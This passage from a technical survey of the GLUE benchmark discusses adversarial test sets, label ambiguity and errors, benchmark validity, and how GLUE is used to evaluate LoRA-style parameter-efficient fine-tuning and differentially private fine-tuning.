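| ALBERT-xxlarge | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.7 | 60.9 |

These scores do not measure how often models fail on ordinary text with typos. The team kept most of the software-generated examples only after they had fooled the BERT and RoBERTa models used in the search, so similar models score low partly because of how the examples were chosen. ELECTRA's score is more informative because ELECTRA was not used to select examples, and its score still fell by more than 50 points.

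Random typos lower accuracy much less. Aspillaga and colleagues changed one word in each MNLI hypothesis by swapping two letters or hitting a neighbouring key, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 85.3%. Adding a phrase that doesn't change the hypothesis's meaning lowered accuracy more, to 64.3% with "and true is true" and 59.0% with "and false is not true". Adding five copies of "and true is true" to the premise lowered it only to 87.5%. The model was more sensitive to extra words in the hypothesis, which is the sentence that contains MNLI's clues.

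Attack software also produces many bad test items. AdvGLUE rejected about 90% of the generated examples, mostly because they failed to fool other models or changed too many words. Annotators could not agree on the label for 30% to 40% of those that passed the automatic checks, and they gave another 20% to 30% a different label from the original. An adversarial test without human checks will therefore count as errors many answers that people would also give.

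*aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests for language models, still includes 576 prompts from AdvGLUE. A current model that does well on them can resist attacks designed for the encoders of 2021. But an attacker would search for new examples that fool the current model, so a good score is limited evidence of security.

### When readers disagree about the label

A wrong answer may not show that a model lacks skill, because some items have no single right answer. MNLI's annotators often disagreed, and the researchers Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski argued in 2019 that much disagreement of this kind arises because readers can reasonably differ about what a sentence implies, not because annotators are careless.

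The ChaosNLI dataset, published in 2020, contains 100 new labels for each of about 1,500 MNLI pairs whose original annotators had disagreed. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) used these labels to study the errors of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. They examined 40 MNLI predictions that counted as errors and found some ambiguity in every case. In one pair, the right label depended on an attitude towards Cuba that the text did not specify, and 31 of the 100 annotators agreed with the model. In another, the model's answer matched the majority of the 100 annotators but not MNLI's official label.

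A doubtful official label can also raise a model's score. In one example from Madaan and colleagues, the model agreed with the official label and most of the 100 annotators did not. Forty examples are too few to estimate how many of the model's errors are real, but they suggest that the last few points on MNLI are weak evidence of its ability.

Accuracy hides another difference between models and people. Suppose that 60% of readers choose "entailment" for a pair and 40% choose "neutral", while a model gives "entailment" a probability of 95% and "neutral" 5%. The model gets full credit although it is much more certain than the readers as a group. Madaan and colleagues measured such differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is the readers' distribution, *Q* is the model's and *M* is the average of the two, then

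JSD = ½ Σ *Pₖ* log₂(*Pₖ*/*Mₖ*) + ½ Σ *Qₖ* log₂(*Qₖ*/*Mₖ*)

The measure is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. In this example it is 0.14. Larger models came closer to the human distributions, but the gap was still much wider than that between two groups of people. A model can therefore reach human accuracy on MNLI without being unsure about the same sentences that people are unsure about.

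### Wrong labels

Some labels are wrong. In the 100 BERT runs, every run missed the same 526 of the 9,815 MNLI development examples, about 5% of the set. In one of these, the premise states that 58 per cent of a hospital company's beds are empty, and the hypothesis repeats this and adds "said the report". The official label is "entailment", although the premise mentions no report. Other examples have sound labels but require counting, or knowing that nodding is different from shaking one's head. The 526 examples are good candidates for checking, but many of their labels are probably right.

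Other evidence from GLUE's data also mixes mistakes with differences of judgment, so it does not give an error rate. Examples are the doctoral students' disagreements with CoLA's labels and the crowdworkers' disagreements with QQP's.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner estimate of label errors for datasets outside GLUE. Several language models relabeled 160 examples from each of four datasets. Two experts then judged the cases where the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either answer. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the dataset. PAWS, the set of paraphrase pairs with scrambled words, had the lowest rate. The method misses errors that the language models repeat, so the true rates may be higher. Correcting the labels raised the measured performance of some models by up to 15%.

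Those rates should not be applied to GLUE, whose makers collected and checked their labels differently. The method would work on GLUE's development sets, without experts having to reread every example. When the language models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, they were right more than two-thirds of the time.

Random label errors also make real differences look smaller. If a share *e* of the labels in a two-label task is wrong, a model with true accuracy *a* has a measured accuracy of

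*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

The measured gap between two models is therefore 1 − 2*e* times the true gap. With 6% wrong labels, a true difference of 4 points would be measured as about 3.5. Systematic errors can be worse, because if the training labels contain the same mistakes, a fine-tuned model can learn them and gain points for repeating them.

### The dispute over "general language understanding"

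In psychology, a test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. GLUE is named for a very broad ability, general language understanding, and critics have questioned whether any fixed set of tasks could measure it. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks, including GLUE, as measures of general progress, although each contains a limited and somewhat arbitrary selection of tasks. On this view, even a GLUE without shortcuts or wrong labels would measure only how well a model does its nine tasks.

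Emily Bender and Alexander Koller went further in 2020, arguing that a system cannot learn meaning if it is trained only on the form of language, meaning text without any connection to the world or to what speakers intend. If they are right, no GLUE score could show that a text-only model understands language in their sense, because its success would always have some other explanation. People who define understanding by what a system can do will not accept this argument. They count results on HANS or on unseen examples as evidence, and think a model understands more if it keeps passing harder and more varied tests.

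Samuel Bowman, who helped create GLUE, and George Dahl took a practical position in 2021. They wanted to repair benchmarks, and set out four requirements:

- a model that does well on the benchmark should also do well on the task in general
- the labels should be accurate and unambiguous
- the test should be large enough to detect the differences that matter
- the benchmark should discourage harmful social bias

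The shortcuts in MNLI are a problem for the requirement that high scores reflect ability at the task in general, and the test sets of MRPC and SST-2 are too small to meet the requirement about size. Bowman and Dahl doubted that collecting examples that fool current models would help, because such examples show where particular models fail but may leave out much of what the task normally involves.

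The same weaknesses are common in newer benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for large language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were open to dispute. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. These figures are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

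Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability being tested, measuring its parts separately and choosing examples that represent the whole task. GLUE does fairly well on separate measurement, because it reports a score for each task and has a diagnostic set. It does less well on the choice of examples, because its team mostly reused existing datasets. Anyone who defends the single average as a measure of general understanding would also have to explain why sentiment in film reviews should count as much as entailment.

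Defenders of the tasks can answer some of the criticism. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that artifacts don't make any individual example wrong. "She never left" can really contradict its premise, and a model that understands both sentences will label the pair correctly. But too many contradictions look like this, so a high score doesn't show whether a model understands the pair or only recognises the pattern. Evidence that a model uses a shortcut also doesn't show that it can do nothing else.

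Larger models also avoid many of the failures that made the early criticism persuasive, as GPT-4o's HANS score and the results on the new Wikipedia items show. But researchers needed HANS and the new items to find this out. In Min and colleagues' experiments, the smaller BERT and GPT-4o are only about 7 points apart on MNLI but 30 points apart on HANS. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score can neither confirm nor refute understanding, which they regard as a matter of degree.

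## Using GLUE to test cheaper fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning produces a new copy of the model for every task. RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa, has 125 million weights, so fine-tuning it on eight GLUE tasks produces eight files of about 500 MB each. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, each copy takes 350 GB. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) avoids this by freezing the pretrained weights and training only a small set of weights for each task. Researchers who propose such a method have to show that it loses little accuracy, and many use GLUE to do so.

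GLUE is convenient for testing cheaper fine-tuning methods because the usual models fit on one GPU and most runs are short. The training sets vary widely in size, so a study can show whether a method needs a lot of data. Published scores for full fine-tuning go back to 2018. Short runs also make it practical to compare many methods. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 methods at seven learning rates on all nine tasks, for a total of 1,260 runs. Few groups would have enough compute to do that with a model of several billion weights.

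One drawback of these small models is that fine-tuning them already takes little memory. Full fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer stores four numbers for every weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. With 32-bit numbers, that is about 2 GB for RoBERTa-base, not counting the intermediate results of the computation. Freezing almost all the weights reduces this to about 0.5 GB, a difference that hardly matters on a 24 GB graphics card. GLUE studies therefore tend to measure how much accuracy a method loses on models that are too small to need the memory savings.

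### Adapters and bias-only training

An adapter is a small network inserted between the existing layers of a model. In the design that Houlsby and colleagues published in 2019, each layer gets two adapters, which work as follows:

1. A matrix reduces the incoming vector from the model's width *d* to a much smaller width *r*.
2. A simple nonlinear function transforms the result.
3. A second matrix expands it to width *d* again.
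4. The adapter adds this to the vector it received, so an adapter with weights near zero changes almost nothing.

Each adapter has 2*dr* + *r* + *d* weights. With *d* = 768 and *r* = 64, that is 99,136 weights, so the 24 adapters in a 12-layer model have about 2.4 million, or 1.9% of the number in RoBERTa-base. Houlsby and colleagues came within 0.4 points of full fine-tuning on GLUE by adding, for each task, weights equal to 3.6% of the original model's total.

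Adapters slow down the finished model because it has to run them in sequence with its own layers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) measured the delay on a medium-sized GPT-2. A single short input took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters and 25.8 milliseconds with Houlsby's design, an increase of 30%. For large batches of long inputs, the increase was only 3% because the GPU was already busy.

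BitFit, published in 2021, trains only the model's existing biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying its input by a weight matrix. RoBERTa-base has about 0.1 million of them, less than 0.1% of its parameters. In a table by Hu and colleagues, BitFit averages 85.2 over eight GLUE tasks, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning.

That 85.2 probably mixes accuracy and F1. BitFit scores 92.7 on MRPC, 2.5 points above full fine-tuning, and 84.0 on QQP, 7.9 points below it. The table labels both columns as accuracy, but these BitFit figures come from earlier work and look like F1 scores, which tend to be higher than accuracy on MRPC and lower on QQP.

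### LoRA

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Hu and colleagues, at Microsoft, started from the hypothesis that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices. If *W₀* is a frozen matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, and *x* is the layer's input, the layer computes

*h* = *W₀x* + (*α*/*r*)*BAx*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *α* is a constant that sets the size of the change. The number *r*, called the rank, is small, often 8. *A* starts with random values and *B* with zeros, so at first the product is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did after pretraining. Training then changes only *A* and *B*. Afterwards the developer can add the scaled product to *W₀* and keep a single matrix, so unlike an adapter, LoRA does not slow the model down.

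For RoBERTa-base, the team applied LoRA to two matrices in each of the 12 layers, those that compute the "queries" and "values" used in attention. Each is 768 × 768 and has 589,824 weights. With rank 8, *A* and *B* have 6,144 weights each. The total is

12 × 2 × (6,144 + 6,144) = 294,912

or about 0.24% of 125 million. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they take up 1.2 MB.

The count leaves out the output layer, which is new for each task and must also be trained. In Hugging Face's version of RoBERTa, that layer includes a 768 × 768 matrix, which has twice as many weights as all of LoRA's matrices combined. Two papers' counts of trained weights are comparable only if both include the output layer or both omit it.

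The savings are much more useful on a large model. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to reduce training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB and the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. Each GPU also processed 43.1 tokens a second instead of 32.5. But LoRA doesn't necessarily save computing time. On GLUE, they trained RoBERTa-base with LoRA for 30 epochs on MNLI and 80 on both CoLA and RTE, while the RoBERTa team's full fine-tuning took at most 10.

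The number of trained weights is also a poor predictor of how much time and memory LoRA's variants need. He et al. tested several of them on Llama 3.1 8B, a generative model with 8 billion weights. DoRA, which learns the size and direction of each weight change separately, trains only 7% more weights than LoRA but took twice as long and needed about 75% more memory. LoHa, which multiplies two LoRA products element by element, trains the same number of weights as LoRA but took 35 hours instead of under 5 and needed three times the memory.

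### Distillation, pruning and quantization

PEFT makes a model cheaper to adapt. Three older techniques make it cheaper to run, and their developers also relied on GLUE.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, usually by matching the probabilities the larger model gives each answer. DistilBERT (2019) has 40% fewer weights than the smaller version of BERT and runs 60% faster, and its developers reported that it keeps 97% of BERT's performance on GLUE. TinyBERT (also 2019) imitates BERT's internal representations too. Its four-layer version is 7.5 times smaller and 9.4 times faster than BERT, and keeps 96.8% of its performance. These percentages make the small models look better than they are, because even a program that labels every SST-2 sentence "positive" would keep more than half of BERT's score on that task. On an average of 80, keeping 97% means losing 2.4 points.

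Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. Gordon, Duh and Andrews reported in *Compressing BERT* (2020) that removing 30% to 40% of BERT's weights did not harm its results on later tasks, but removing more did. A pruned model takes less space but often runs no faster, because ordinary hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number.

Quantization stores each number with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts a model's size to a quarter. I-BERT (2021) runs RoBERTa entirely with integers and reports GLUE scores close to the original's, at 2.4 to 4 times the speed. Quantization also combines well with LoRA, since the frozen weights can be stored at low precision while the small matrices train at full precision. He et al. note that this allows fine-tuning of models with 32 billion weights on a consumer graphics card.

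### LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning

In the original LoRA results for RoBERTa-base, LoRA appears to outperform full fine-tuning. The MNLI score combines the matched and mismatched sets, and the table leaves out WNLI.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 63.6 | 63.4 |
| SST-2 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| MRPC | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| STS-B | 91.2 | 91.5 |
| QQP | 91.9 | 90.8 |
| MNLI | 87.6 | 87.5 |
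| QNLI | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| RTE | 78.7 | 86.6 |
| **Average** | **86.4** | **87.2** |

LoRA's average is 0.9 points higher before rounding, but RTE alone contributes 1.0 point. Over the other seven tasks, full fine-tuning averages 87.4 and LoRA 87.3. The RTE gap is about 22 of the 277 development examples, which is too large to attribute to noise.

The most likely cause is extra training on MNLI. For MRPC, RTE and STS-B, Hu and colleagues started from LoRA matrices that they had already trained on MNLI, which helps most on RTE. They write that the full fine-tuning baseline also had this extra training. But they took the baseline's scores from the RoBERTa team, which reported its development results for single-task training and used the MNLI start for its leaderboard entry.

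Later LoRA runs on the same model also suggest that starting from MNLI raised the RTE score. The best RTE score that He and colleagues got with LoRA was 78.3. *AdaFRUGAL* (Bui and Ta, 2026), a paper on saving memory during training, lists 79.2 for LoRA. Neither paper describes starting from a model trained on MNLI, and both scores are close to the 78.7 for full fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues ran LoRA on RoBERTa-large with and without the MNLI start. It averaged 89.0 with the MNLI start and 88.6 without it, compared with 88.9 for full fine-tuning. The runs without the MNLI start also used shorter inputs and a fixed batch size. So LoRA comes very close to full fine-tuning on GLUE while training a tiny fraction of the weights, but the table is weak evidence that it does better.

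Their comparison with adapters is fairer, because they retrained both methods on RoBERTa-large without the MNLI start. With 0.8 million trained weights each, LoRA averaged 88.6 and Houlsby's adapters 86.4. RTE again accounts for about 70% of the gap, and the adapters' RTE scores varied a lot between runs. Without RTE, LoRA's lead shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.8. A later adapter design with 3 million trained weights nearly matched LoRA, averaging 88.4.

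### A copied baseline

AdaFRUGAL trains all the weights but keeps Adam's running averages for only some of them at a time. In Bui and Ta's GLUE table, all eight full fine-tuning scores, including 63.6 on CoLA, 94.8 on SST-2 and 90.2 on MRPC, are identical to those in the LoRA paper. Bui and Ta describe the table's results as averages over three runs, but this row is the only one without standard deviations. It was almost certainly copied from the LoRA paper, where Hu and colleagues had themselves copied the scores, so the 2026 table compares a new method with training runs from 2019.

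The best version of AdaFRUGAL averages 86.8 in that table, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning. This difference also comes from RTE, where AdaFRUGAL scores 82.5, 3.8 points more than the old full fine-tuning baseline. The two methods tie at an average of 87.4 on the other seven tasks. The RTE gap is about the smallest that can be reliably detected on the task's development set, even when both methods are run the same way, and here the software, the search for settings and the number of runs may all have differed. AdaFRUGAL beats its predecessor, FRUGAL, by 0.1 points.

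In *PEFT-Bench*, a benchmark for fine-tuning methods, Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025) describe a trend of copying baseline scores from related papers instead of rerunning the experiments, partly because many papers lack working code or enough detail. They consider this incorrect unless the new experiment exactly matches the original conditions. Rerunning full fine-tuning takes little compute for a model as small as RoBERTa-base, so there is little reason to skip it.

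### A weak baseline

A baseline that researchers ran themselves can still be unfair. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *TuckA*, a PEFT method that combines several small sets of trained weights and chooses among them for each batch of inputs, and tested it on DeBERTaV3-base. The table compares LoRA with the version of TuckA that has the best average. MRPC and QQP scores are averages of accuracy and F1.

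| Task | Learning rate for LoRA | LoRA | TuckA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 69.4 | 71.6 | 2.2 |
| MRPC | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 92.2 | 92.8 | 0.6 |
| QNLI | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 92.5 | 94.4 | 1.9 |
| QQP | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 83.6 | 89.0 | 5.4 |
| RTE | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 87.7 | 88.1 | 0.4 |
| SST-2 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 94.4 | 96.4 | 2.1 |
| **Average** | | **86.6** | **88.7** | **2.1** |

This time the gain comes largely from a large task, QQP, where LoRA's score is suspiciously low. Four of the other five competing methods in the paper scored between 87.3 and 90.0 on QQP. The exception is DoRA, which is closely related to LoRA and used the same learning rate.

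That learning rate may have been too high. When He and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on QQP with LoRA, F1 was 88.2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but at 5 × 10⁻⁴ the run collapsed and F1 was zero. With DoRA, F1 fell from 88.1 to 85.5 between the same two rates. Their model and settings were different, so this doesn't prove that TuckA's baseline had the same problem. But the three tasks on which Lei and colleagues trained LoRA at 8 × 10⁻⁴ account for three quarters of TuckA's total gain. If LoRA had matched TuckA on QQP, the average gap would have been 1.2 points.

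Lei and colleagues write that they tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each task. They probably did not do so separately for each method, because they list the same settings for BOFT as for the related method OFT on all six tasks, and their settings for DoRA and LoRA differ only by one epoch on QQP.

The paper cites the LoRA paper's protocol, but its table leaves out two of that protocol's eight tasks, STS-B and MNLI (the largest), so its averages can't be compared with the usual eight-task averages. All the results come from a single random seed. TuckA leads VeRA, the strongest competitor in the table, by only 0.4 points, and one more correct answer on RTE raises the six-task average by 0.06 points.

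### What happens when researchers retune LoRA

Researchers usually don't tune their baselines. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. Only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together.

The team then compared LoRA with nine variants on generative models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights, searching a wide range of learning rates. Some of the variants work best at quite different rates. PiSSA, for example, which starts LoRA's matrices from the largest components of the pretrained weights instead of random values and zeros, works best at a lower rate. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 1B on mathematics problems, averaged over three runs.

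| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.5 | 19.1 |

A paper that ran both methods at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would report a gain of 3.1 points for PiSSA, while one that used 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ would report a loss of 1.4 points. When each method uses its best rate, their scores differ by 0.2 points. Across the study's models and tasks, the tuned methods scored within about two points of one another.

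Lee and colleagues attribute the different learning rates to the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply its slope changes as the weights move. In classical theory, the best learning rate is roughly proportional to 1/*λ*, where *λ* is the largest curvature in any direction. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small generative model, PiSSA starts from a point where *λ* is about ten times LoRA's, and its best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's.

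They warn that their findings may not extend to encoder models. He and colleagues tested one such model, RoBERTa-base, on GLUE, trying every method at the same seven learning rates. The best rates differed even more. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, LoRA averaged 78.8 and HiRA, a variant that multiplies its update by the pretrained weights, averaged 61.4. At 10⁻³, LoRA fell to 43.6 and HiRA rose to 79.6.

He et al. conclude that LoRA matches or beats most of its variants, and that only RaSA, which shares part of its trained matrices across layers, clearly beats it on GLUE. Whether RaSA clearly beats LoRA depends on how one computes the average. The published averages include WNLI and use one learning rate for all nine tasks. The other columns below show averages computed from the same runs under different rules.

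| Method | Published average, nine tasks | Same runs without WNLI | Best rate for each task, without WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaSA | 81.4 | 84.5 | 84.9 |
| ReLoRA | 80.6 | 83.6 | 84.5 |
| LoRA-One | 80.2 | 82.8 | 85.2 |
| LoRA | 79.7 | 83.6 | 85.1 |
| DoRA | 79.2 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| PiSSA | 78.2 | 83.1 | 84.4 |

ReLoRA's published lead over LoRA comes entirely from WNLI, where it got 40 of the 71 development examples right and LoRA got 34. A program that always gives the more common label would also get 40 right, as did several runs that had collapsed on every other task.

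Most papers tune the learning rate separately for each task. Doing so here moves LoRA ahead of RaSA, and from seventh to second among all 20 methods. This new order isn't reliable either, because 16 of the methods are within 1.2 points of the top and each result comes from one seed. Each result is also the best of ten epochs, measured on the same examples used to choose the learning rate.

### Do GLUE rankings carry over to large generative models?

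LoRA provides the strongest evidence that GLUE results carry over to larger models. It roughly tied with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa, and Hu and colleagues then found much the same on GPT-3, which has 1,400 times as many weights. They tested GPT-3 on MNLI, on turning questions into database queries (WikiSQL), and on summarising conversations.

The same experiment shows how a GLUE task can hide a loss in performance. "Prompt vectors" in the table refers to a method that keeps the model's weights fixed and trains the representations of extra input tokens.

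| Method | Trained weights | MNLI, matched | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 89.5 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | 37.7 million | 91.6 | 74.0 |
| Houlsby's adapters | 40.1 million | 91.5 | 73.2 |
| BitFit | 14.2 million | 91.0 | 71.3 |
| Prompt vectors | 3.2 million | 88.6 | 63.1 |

Training prompt vectors costs less than a point on MNLI and almost 11 points on WikiSQL. BitFit beats full fine-tuning on MNLI and loses to it by 2.5 points on WikiSQL. Someone who had seen only the MNLI column would have judged all of these methods safe. (Full fine-tuning does oddly badly on MNLI, so that run may not show the most it can do, although the team tuned the learning rate for every method.)

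Training few weights may be enough for MNLI because the task requires only a small change to a model that already handles English well. Raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 on GPT-3 moved the MNLI score only from 91.3 to 91.4. Writing code seems to require a larger change. When He and colleagues raised the rank from 8 to 128 on Llama 3.1 8B, its best score on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, rose by 3.3 points. Lee and colleagues also cite earlier work in which LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning on difficult programming and mathematics tasks. A tie with full fine-tuning on GLUE is therefore poor evidence that a method with few trained weights will be enough for harder tasks.

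GLUE rankings of LoRA's variants carry over to other tasks even less well. LoRA+, which uses a higher learning rate for one of the two matrices, had the best score on grade-school mathematics in He and colleagues' experiments, but its published GLUE average never reached LoRA's. RandLoRA was one of only two variants to beat LoRA on HumanEval, but its GLUE average was more than two points lower. The leads on the generative tasks were very small (0.08 points for LoRA+), so much of the change in ranking is probably noise. Across GLUE, mathematics, code and image classification, ordinary LoRA is still about as good as most of its variants once tuned.

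Testing PEFT methods directly on generative models avoids the problem. Belanec and colleagues object that developers of these methods rely too much on GLUE and SuperGLUE, whose data many large models have already been trained on, and often report their main results only for older kinds of model. Their benchmark runs seven methods, including LoRA and BitFit, on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using 27 datasets that include eight GLUE tasks and several sets of mathematics and programming problems. They choose checkpoints using 10% of the training data and use the public development sets only for the final score.

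PEFT-Bench also combines accuracy and cost in one number. If *P* is a method's score on a task, *Mᵢ* its cost of type *i* and *Cᵢ* a reference cost, the combined score is

*P* × Π (1 + *Mᵢ*/*Cᵢ*)^(−*βᵢ*)

The combined score penalizes a method for its number of trained weights, the computation it needs when the model runs, and the memory it needs for training. Each *β* sets how much one of these penalties counts, and this choice can decide which method ranks first. For example, suppose only memory is penalized, and there are two invented methods, one that scores 85 using half the reference amount of memory and another that scores 80 using a tenth of it. The second method ranks higher with *β* = 1, by 72.7 to 56.7, but the first ranks higher with *β* = 0.1, by 81.6 to 79.2. In the team's own results, LoRA came first when the number of trained weights counted for less. Readers who have a fixed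 memory limit will learn more from the separate measurements than from the combined score.

Unless they state otherwise, Belanec and colleagues train every method in their benchmark with the same settings, including a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The retuning studies show that this is a weakness. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, LoRA needed a learning rate several times higher to reach its best score.

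## Using GLUE to test private fine-tuning

Suppose a group of hospitals fine-tunes a language model on patients' notes. Private text can leak in three places:

- The finished model may reveal its training data. An attacker may get it to reproduce a note, or work out whether a particular patient's note was in the training set.
- If the hospitals train the model together without pooling their notes, the updates they send to a central server may reveal the notes.
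- When a doctor later sends a new note to a model on someone else's server, the server's operator can read it.

Researchers call solutions to all three problems "private" and often test them on GLUE. The benchmark's texts are public and only stand in for sensitive ones, so these studies measure how much the protection lowers accuracy or increases time or memory use. A solution to one problem usually doesn't solve the others. For instance, the server's operator can still see every query sent to a model trained with a privacy guarantee.

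### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy (DP) limits what a finished model can reveal about any one training record. A training algorithm *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training data. If δ is negligible, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε)), which is 73% for ε = 1, 95% for ε = 3 and 99.9% for ε = 6.7. These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn far less, but at ε = 6.7 the guarantee alone rules out very little.

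The other number, δ, allows a small chance of complete failure. A program that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0, and with *n* records it would publish *n*δ of them on average. So δ should be well below 1/*n*, which is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for MNLI's training set.

### How DP-SGD works

Most private fine-tuning uses DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) or a close relative. Each training step changes the usual procedure in three ways, and the developer also has to keep count of the privacy spent:

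1. Sample. The program puts each of the *N* training examples in the batch with probability *B*/*N*, so the batch has *B* examples on average.
2. Clip. It computes a separate gradient *gᵢ* for every example and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit *C* to length *C*. No example can then move the sum by more than *C*.
3. Add noise. It adds random noise *z* to the sum, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σC* for each weight, and updates the model with the noisy average.
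4. Count the budget. A program called a privacy accountant computes ε from the noise multiplier *σ*, the sampling rate, the number of steps and the chosen δ. Developers usually fix ε first and look for the *σ* that achieves it.

The noisy average gradient is

*ḡ* = (1/*B*) × [Σ *gᵢ* × min(1, *C*/‖*gᵢ*‖) + *z*]

The noise in this average has a standard deviation of *σC*/*B*, so larger batches reduce it. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) found that the small batches and low learning rates of ordinary fine-tuning work badly with DP-SGD.

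Clipping also takes a lot of memory, because ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients, while DP-SGD needs the length of each example's gradient. Li and colleagues compute these lengths without storing the gradients, using a method they call ghost clipping. For a text of *T* word pieces, let the rows of *a* be the inputs to a linear layer and the rows of *g* the gradients at its outputs. The layer's gradient is *gᵀa*, which can have millions of entries, but its squared length equals the sum of the element-by-element products of *aaᵀ* and *ggᵀ*, which are only *T* × *T*. Ghost clipping lets private training use almost as little memory as ordinary training, but it requires an extra backward pass.

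### The 2021 results

Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) combined DP-SGD with LoRA in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*. The table shows their accuracies for RoBERTa-large. Their main runs used ε = 6.7, with δ = 10⁻⁵ for SST-2 and QNLI and δ = 10⁻⁶ for MNLI and QQP.

| Task | No privacy | ε = 6.7 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.2 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 86.8 |
| QQP | 92.2 | 87.4 | 86.8 | 85.2 |
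| QNLI | 94.7 | 90.8 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| SST-2 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 94.1 | 93.1 |
| **Average** | **93.4** | **90.3** | **89.6** | **88.3** |

The paper's best-known result is a loss of 2.4 points on MNLI. On QNLI the loss is 3.9 points, which raises the error rate by about 74%, from 5.3% to 9.2%.

Oddly, the weakest guarantee lowers the average score by 3.1 points, while the much stronger one at ε = 1 lowers it by only 2.0 more. Part of the first drop is unrelated to privacy. Yu and colleagues took the "no privacy" scores from the RoBERTa paper, which trained all the weights with its own settings. When Yu's team reran the ε = 6.7 experiments with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and with larger batches for the larger datasets, the average rose to 91.3 and MNLI to 89.0. The better settings thus recovered about a third of the 3.1-point drop under the same privacy guarantee.

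The same problem had a much larger effect on private full fine-tuning, a competing method. In the first experiments, it scored only 53.1 on MNLI with RoBERTa-base, compared with 83.5 for private LoRA. Li and colleagues traced similarly poor results in an earlier paper to a bug in the handling of 16-bit numbers. With their set-up, private full fine-tuning scored 83.2.

Li and colleagues found that methods that train few weights don't necessarily do much better under DP. One would expect them to, because the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trained weights. They trained all of RoBERTa-large's weights and turned each task into filling in a blank, which is closer to what the model did in pretraining. For SST-2, the program adds "It is" and a blank to the review and compares the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible". The table gives their results, averaged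 over three seeds, with δ = 1/(2*n*).

| Privacy level | MNLI, matched | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 3 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 90.8 | 93.0 |
| ε = 8 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 93.8 |

At ε = 8 the average is about 89.9, roughly 1.4 points below the LoRA rerun. The two privacy budgets, 8 and 6.7, are closer than they look because the teams calculated ε differently. The ε = 8 runs have an ε between 6.7 and 7.2 when calculated by a method like the one Yu and colleagues used. However, Li and colleagues took their settings from a text-generation task and did not tune them for GLUE, so LoRA's lead may partly reflect better tuning.

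ε also depends on δ. In the LoRA experiments, the MNLI run with ε = 1 at δ = 1/*n* has ε = 1.61 at δ = 1/(1,000*n*), although the model and the noise are the same.

### Results since 2021

*FIBER* (2026) presents a new private optimizer and compares it with earlier results for RoBERTa-large. Its best scores are close to those without privacy.

| | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
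| Yu and colleagues, ε = 1 | 86.8 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 93.1 | 88.3 |
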